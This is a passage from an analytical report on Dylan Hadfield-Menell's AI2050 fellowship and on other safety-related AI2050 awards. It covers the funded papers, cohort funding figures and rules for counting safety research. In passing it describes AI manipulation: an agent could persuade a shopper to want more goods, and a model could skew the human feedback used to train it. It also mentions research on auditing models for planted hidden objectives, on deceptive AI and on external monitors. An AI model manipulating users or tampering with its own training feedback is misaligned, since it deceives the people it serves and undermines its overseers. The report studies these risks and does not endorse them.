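A second paper, *Distributional Preference Learning*, credits the fellowship for Hadfield-Menell's contribution only. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training chatbots on people's choices between pairs of responses. They proved that when those choices depend on information the system lacks, such as who is choosing, it ranks responses by how often people would choose them over the alternatives. This matches a voting rule called the Borda count, which can give too little weight to strong preferences and can reward people for misreporting what they want.

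For example, suppose a college-advice chatbot could mention a grant for low-income students. 80% of its users have high incomes and find this slightly annoying, which counts as -1 for each of them, while the other 20% gain 20 each. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 per user on average, but 80% of the feedback goes against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose instead learning a range of possible scores for each response. A cautious system can then judge responses by the low end of the range. They tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard scoring model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious version. Accuracy at picking the more helpful response to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

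This research fits the part of the project statement about managing uncertainty over rewards, but the uncertainty here comes from disagreement hidden in the data and would remain even with unlimited data. Unlike GOOD, the method does not try to add new goals to the set the system considers possible.

Two of Hadfield-Menell's 2026 papers cover related subjects but do not mention the fellowship. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can skew the human feedback used to train it if its better answers also carry a bias. It credits Korean government funding and support from Google. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) presents a way to estimate more accurately how likely a model is to solve a mathematics problem. It credits a gift from Effective Giving and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

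The fellowship may have supported other work. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists 24 papers from 2023 to 2025 but omits at least one, *Distributional Preference Learning*.

### Manipulation

Neither of the two credited papers addresses how to stop AI systems manipulating people, although the programme's 2024 interview presented manipulation as a central subject of the project. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which people influence the system by misreporting. Ma and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues' research on changing preferences, but only to support the point that people revise their goals as they talk.

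The open-universe assistance game could reward manipulation. An agent gets more reward when it satisfies more goals, and the goals can change during the interaction. An agent that buys a shopper the ingredients for a cake satisfies one goal, but it could satisfy four by first persuading the shopper to want candles, sprinkles and napkins as well. GOOD does not directly maximise this reward, and the experiments do not show it manipulating people. An agent that did maximise the reward would need a further rule about which changes it may cause in a person's goals.

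## The award among AI2050's safety-related fellowships

AI2050 named 127 fellows between 2022 and 2026. Thirty were Senior Fellows, who are established researchers, and 97 were Early Career Fellows like Hadfield-Menell.

| Cohort | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows | Announced money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | up to $4 million (early career only) |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | up to $12.5 million |
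| 2024 | 5 | 20 | up to $12 million |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | more than $18 million |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | up to $16 million |

The 2023 figure combines two announcements. Schmidt Futures set aside up to $7 million for the senior fellows, and Schmidt Sciences set aside $5.5 million for the early career fellows. That averages up to $1 million per senior fellow and about $289,000 per early career fellow, so a senior award could be worth more than three times as much as an early career award like Hadfield-Menell's.

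The 2024 and 2026 sums are easy to confuse. Moore and Halpern link their mention of the 2026 cohort to Schmidt Sciences' 2024 announcement, which gives the $12 million figure.

The sums in the table total about $62.5 million, half of the Schmidts' $125 million commitment. Five senior awards in 2022 would add about $5 million if they matched the following year's average. The rest may have gone to collaborations, computing and running costs, or may still be unspent.

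### Which awards count as safety research

AI2050 funds safety research alongside work on subjects such as drug discovery, particle physics and employment, so the number of safety awards depends on how one defines safety research. Schmidt Sciences' profiles of the fellows help identify these awards because they have labels based on the Hard Problems list. "Alignment" refers to the third problem, and "Assurance" to the second, which covers safety, security and robustness.

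A reasonable main rule is to count an award if it has either label. If a fellow's project is described only in an announcement, the award counts if the project mainly aims to make AI reflect human values, or to prevent, detect or correct harmful behaviour.

A narrow rule counts only awards labelled "Alignment" and announced projects about the goals or values an AI system follows. A broad rule adds differently labelled projects with safe or trustworthy AI as a stated aim, and fellows who specialise in the security or verification of AI systems, even if no project description confirms a link to safety.

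The table applies these rules to 23 fellows whose work is close to the subject. The last column gives the strictest rule that includes each award. "Field" marks an entry that describes the fellow's research in general instead of the funded project.

| Cohort | Fellow | Project or field | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Systems that stay uncertain about goals and revise the set they consider | Narrow |
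| 2022 | Percy Liang (senior) | Measuring and explaining how large AI models behave | Main |
| 2022 | Aditi Raghunathan | Systems that keep working in unfamiliar conditions | Main |
| 2022 | Stuart Russell (senior) | Provably safe AI built with probabilistic programs | Broad |
| 2022 | Huan Zhang | Field: mathematical verification of neural networks | Broad |
| 2023 | Gillian Hadfield (senior) | AI that understands and respects human norms | Narrow |
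| 2023 | Dan Hendrycks | Understanding and adjusting the inner workings of AI models | Narrow |
| 2023 | Jacob Steinhardt | AI systems that explain other AI systems | Narrow |
| 2023 | Chelsea Finn | Field: robots and other agents that learn through interaction | Main |
| 2023 | Josh Tenenbaum (senior) | AI that learns and reasons more as people do | Broad |
| 2024 | Yejin Choi (senior) | AI that reflects many human value systems | Narrow |
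| 2024 | Roger Grosse (senior) | Limits on the probability of rare, harmful behaviour | Narrow |
| 2024 | Pang Wei Koh | Field: reliable machine learning | Main |
| 2024 | Eric Wong | Field: debugging models and guaranteeing their behaviour | Main |
| 2025 | Adam Gleave | Auditing AI models for hidden objectives | Narrow |
| 2025 | Christian Schroeder de Witt | Field: security among interacting AI agents | Broad |
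| 2025 | Dawn Song (senior) | Field: computer security and AI security | Broad |
| 2026 | Francis Bach (senior) | An external check on the actions of AI systems | Main |
| 2026 | Sahar Abdelnabi | Preventing excessive trust between AI agents | Main |
| 2026 | Maksym Andriushchenko | Measuring AI capabilities and risks | Main |
| 2026 | Andrea Bajcsy | Steering general-purpose robots away from unsafe behaviour | Main |
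| 2026 | Daniel Fried | Ways for AI agents to verify one another's commitments | Broad |
| 2026 | Florian Tramèr | Field: security and privacy of machine learning | Broad |

Seven awards meet the narrow rule, 16 the main rule and 23 the broad rule, or 6%, 13% and 18% of all the fellowships. These totals are minimums, because other fellows, such as Nicolas Papernot and Chaowei Xiao, also work on the security of machine learning. If the projects of Zhang, Schroeder de Witt, Song and Tramèr match their fields, 20 awards meet the main rule. Hadfield-Menell's award meets all three rules and is the only 2022 award in the table that meets the narrow one.

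Schmidt Sciences has changed the labels on two awards. Its profile of Roger Grosse used to list his award under the safety and robustness problem and now lists it under "Alignment". Its profile of Raghunathan used to list her award under the first hard problem, more capable and general AI, and now lists it under "Assurance". Using the old labels for these two fellows would reduce the narrow count to six and the main count to 15.

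Eric Wong's and Pang Wei Koh's profiles both list "Assurance". Chelsea Finn's place in the main count is less certain, because an earlier profile of her has the same wording that Grosse's and Wong's once had, and those two awards now have different labels.

### Russell's award and Hadfield-Menell's

Schmidt Sciences labels Stuart Russell's profile "Capabilities", but his project aims for general-purpose AI that is interpretable and provably safe, so labels alone are not enough to identify the safety-related fellowships. The project relies on probabilistic programming, which expresses uncertain knowledge as computer programs that a machine can reason with. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, Russell said he wanted people to be able to understand rigorously what an AI system knows, what it wants and what it will do. He presented this as an alternative to today's deep learning, whose systems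 he called "completely mysterious".

Russell advised Hadfield-Menell's doctorate at Berkeley and worked with him on assistance games, the off-switch game and inverse reward design. Both researchers think machines should represent uncertainty explicitly. Russell also did early work on open-universe probability models, and Hadfield-Menell's later open-universe assistance games share the "open-universe" name.

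However, their AI2050 projects tackle different parts of the problem. Russell's is about how to build a machine whose reasoning people can verify, and Hadfield-Menell's is about what such a machine should try to do. A machine with provably sound reasoning could still pursue an incomplete objective, and one that represents people's goals well may be hard to trust if nobody can verify how it acts on them. GOOD has the second weakness because it relies on language models to interpret its list of goals.

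### Four approaches to the same mistake

A single example makes the differences between the other projects easier to see. Suppose an AI agent shops for Zoe, the simulated user with a nut allergy in the tests of GOOD, and puts almonds in her cart.

In Hadfield-Menell's approach, this is a failure to learn her goals. The agent should have considered that she might need to avoid some foods, asked about it and added "no nuts" to its list.

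Raghunathan's approach applies when the agent knows about the allergy but fails in an unfamiliar situation, such as a shop that labels its products unusually. She told Schmidt Sciences that current machine-learning systems are "brittle" and can fail when conditions differ slightly from those in training. She seeks guarantees that systems will avoid unexpected errors and that their performance will decline gradually when someone attacks them. Hadfield-Menell's lava example also dealt with unfamiliar settings, but his answer was to make the robot more cautious, whereas robustness research tries to keep its performance reliable. Robustness doesn't help if the agent has the wrong goal, because it would still buy the almonds.

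Percy Liang's project would help measure how often such mistakes happen. According to his Schmidt Sciences profile, he set out to develop measures for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The resulting papers include *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and an index of how transparent model developers are. An evaluation might show that one model buys forbidden items twice as often as another, which would help a shop choose between them but would not fix either one. The project also includes building more reliable models and studying how capabilities emerge in training.

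Bach's project deals with AI systems already in use. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes an external auditing layer that would compare a system's behaviour with explicit safety constraints. The layer would assess whether the evidence supports an action, or whether the system needs more information or should defer. In Zoe's case, the auditor could stop the purchase even if the shopping agent had misunderstood her.

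Bach's auditor could catch an agent that is confident and wrong because, unlike deference in the off-switch game, it does not rely on the agent's own doubts. But it does rely on someone writing the right constraints, which brings back the problem of incomplete objectives. For someone allergic to nuts and shellfish, a list that forbids only nuts would let through a dangerous meal. The two approaches could therefore be combined, using goal learning to suggest constraints for the auditor to enforce.

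### Other ways to find hidden faults

Several fellows study what happens inside an AI system, which Hadfield-Menell's project does not directly address. Dan Hendrycks works on representation engineering, which Schmidt Sciences describes as breaking AI systems into parts that are easier to control and reprogram. Its profile of him gives the example of adjusting a deceptive AI to make it more truthful. Jacob Steinhardt wants AI systems to discover how other AI systems behave and where they may fail. According to his Schmidt Sciences profile, his project includes ways to verify the resulting explanations without trusting the systems that produced them.

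Gleave's project aims to detect objectives that a model conceals. According to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (FAR.AI, 2025), the announcement by the research organisation he runs, researchers first create models with sophisticated hidden behaviours, then develop tools to find and remove them. Because the researchers planted these behaviours, they can measure how much the tools miss. Tools that work on planted behaviours may still fail on ones that arise by accident in training. An audit of this kind would complement GOOD, whose readable list of goals does not prove that the underlying model has no others.

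Grosse studies behaviour too rare for ordinary tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. A test of 10,000 requests would miss it about 99% of the time, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service handling ten million requests daily. According to Schmidt Sciences, Grosse is looking for ways to put an upper limit on the probability of such behaviour. GOOD's tests were far too small to detect a fault that rare.

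Two senior fellows work closer to Hadfield-Menell's subject. Choi is developing algorithms and measures for AI that reflects several value systems at once, while GOOD serves one user at a time. Gillian Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell's co-author on incomplete contracts, studies how AI can take part when people make and change their rules. Schmidt Sciences calls such a system "normatively competent" in its profile of her. Her project takes up the conjecture about norms in their joint paper. It starts from society's rules, whereas Hadfield-Menell's conversational work starts from what an individual user says.

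Some of the 2026 projects concern groups of AI agents, which the standard assistance game does not cover. Abdelnabi is working on defences for agents that trust each other too much. Kohlhaas describes Fried's project as a way for agents to verify commitments that people can also understand. Bajcsy's robots would predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help, so her project is the closest of the three to Hadfield-Menell's work.

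### Funding people and funding projects

Schmidt Sciences also funds safety research outside the fellowships. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for AI safety research, enough for 33 fellowships at $300,000, the maximum for Hadfield-Menell's. It later issued a call for proposals under the name Science of Trustworthy AI. Its *Awardees* lists more than 50 people under that name, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, though some may have received money from the February 2025 funding.

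AI2050 selects people through closed nominations and gives them a broad set of problems to work on, whereas project funding starts with a specific proposal. An open call for proposals can reach researchers whom no nominator knows. Reviewers can compare the proposals, and the funder has a clearer standard for judging the results. But researchers must commit to a plan early, which suits an established method better than an idea still taking shape. Hadfield-Menell's open-ended project statement was enough for a fellowship but would have been a weak project proposal.

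A fellow's research can range widely. Russell's profile lists five papers, only one of which has probabilistic programs in its title. The others include a study of whether a chess-playing neural network looks ahead. This freedom lets researchers follow unexpected results, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the original project succeeded.

Schmidt Sciences' records of its fellows' output are also uneven. Raghunathan's profile lists eleven papers and Liang's ten, while Hadfield-Menell's lists only an interview, even though at least two papers credit his fellowship. The lists are therefore a poor basis for comparing what the awards produced.

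The same person can receive both kinds of funding. Song, Andriushchenko and Bajcsy are AI2050 fellows, and *Awardees* lists them under Science of Trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences' team page for Percy Liang associates him with both AI2050 and AI Safety Science.

*Awardees* lists Hadfield-Menell only under AI2050. Since it lists some people under two programmes, this suggests that he had no separate project grant from Schmidt Sciences. But the list is incomplete (it omits Song's 2025 fellowship, for example), so he may have had one.
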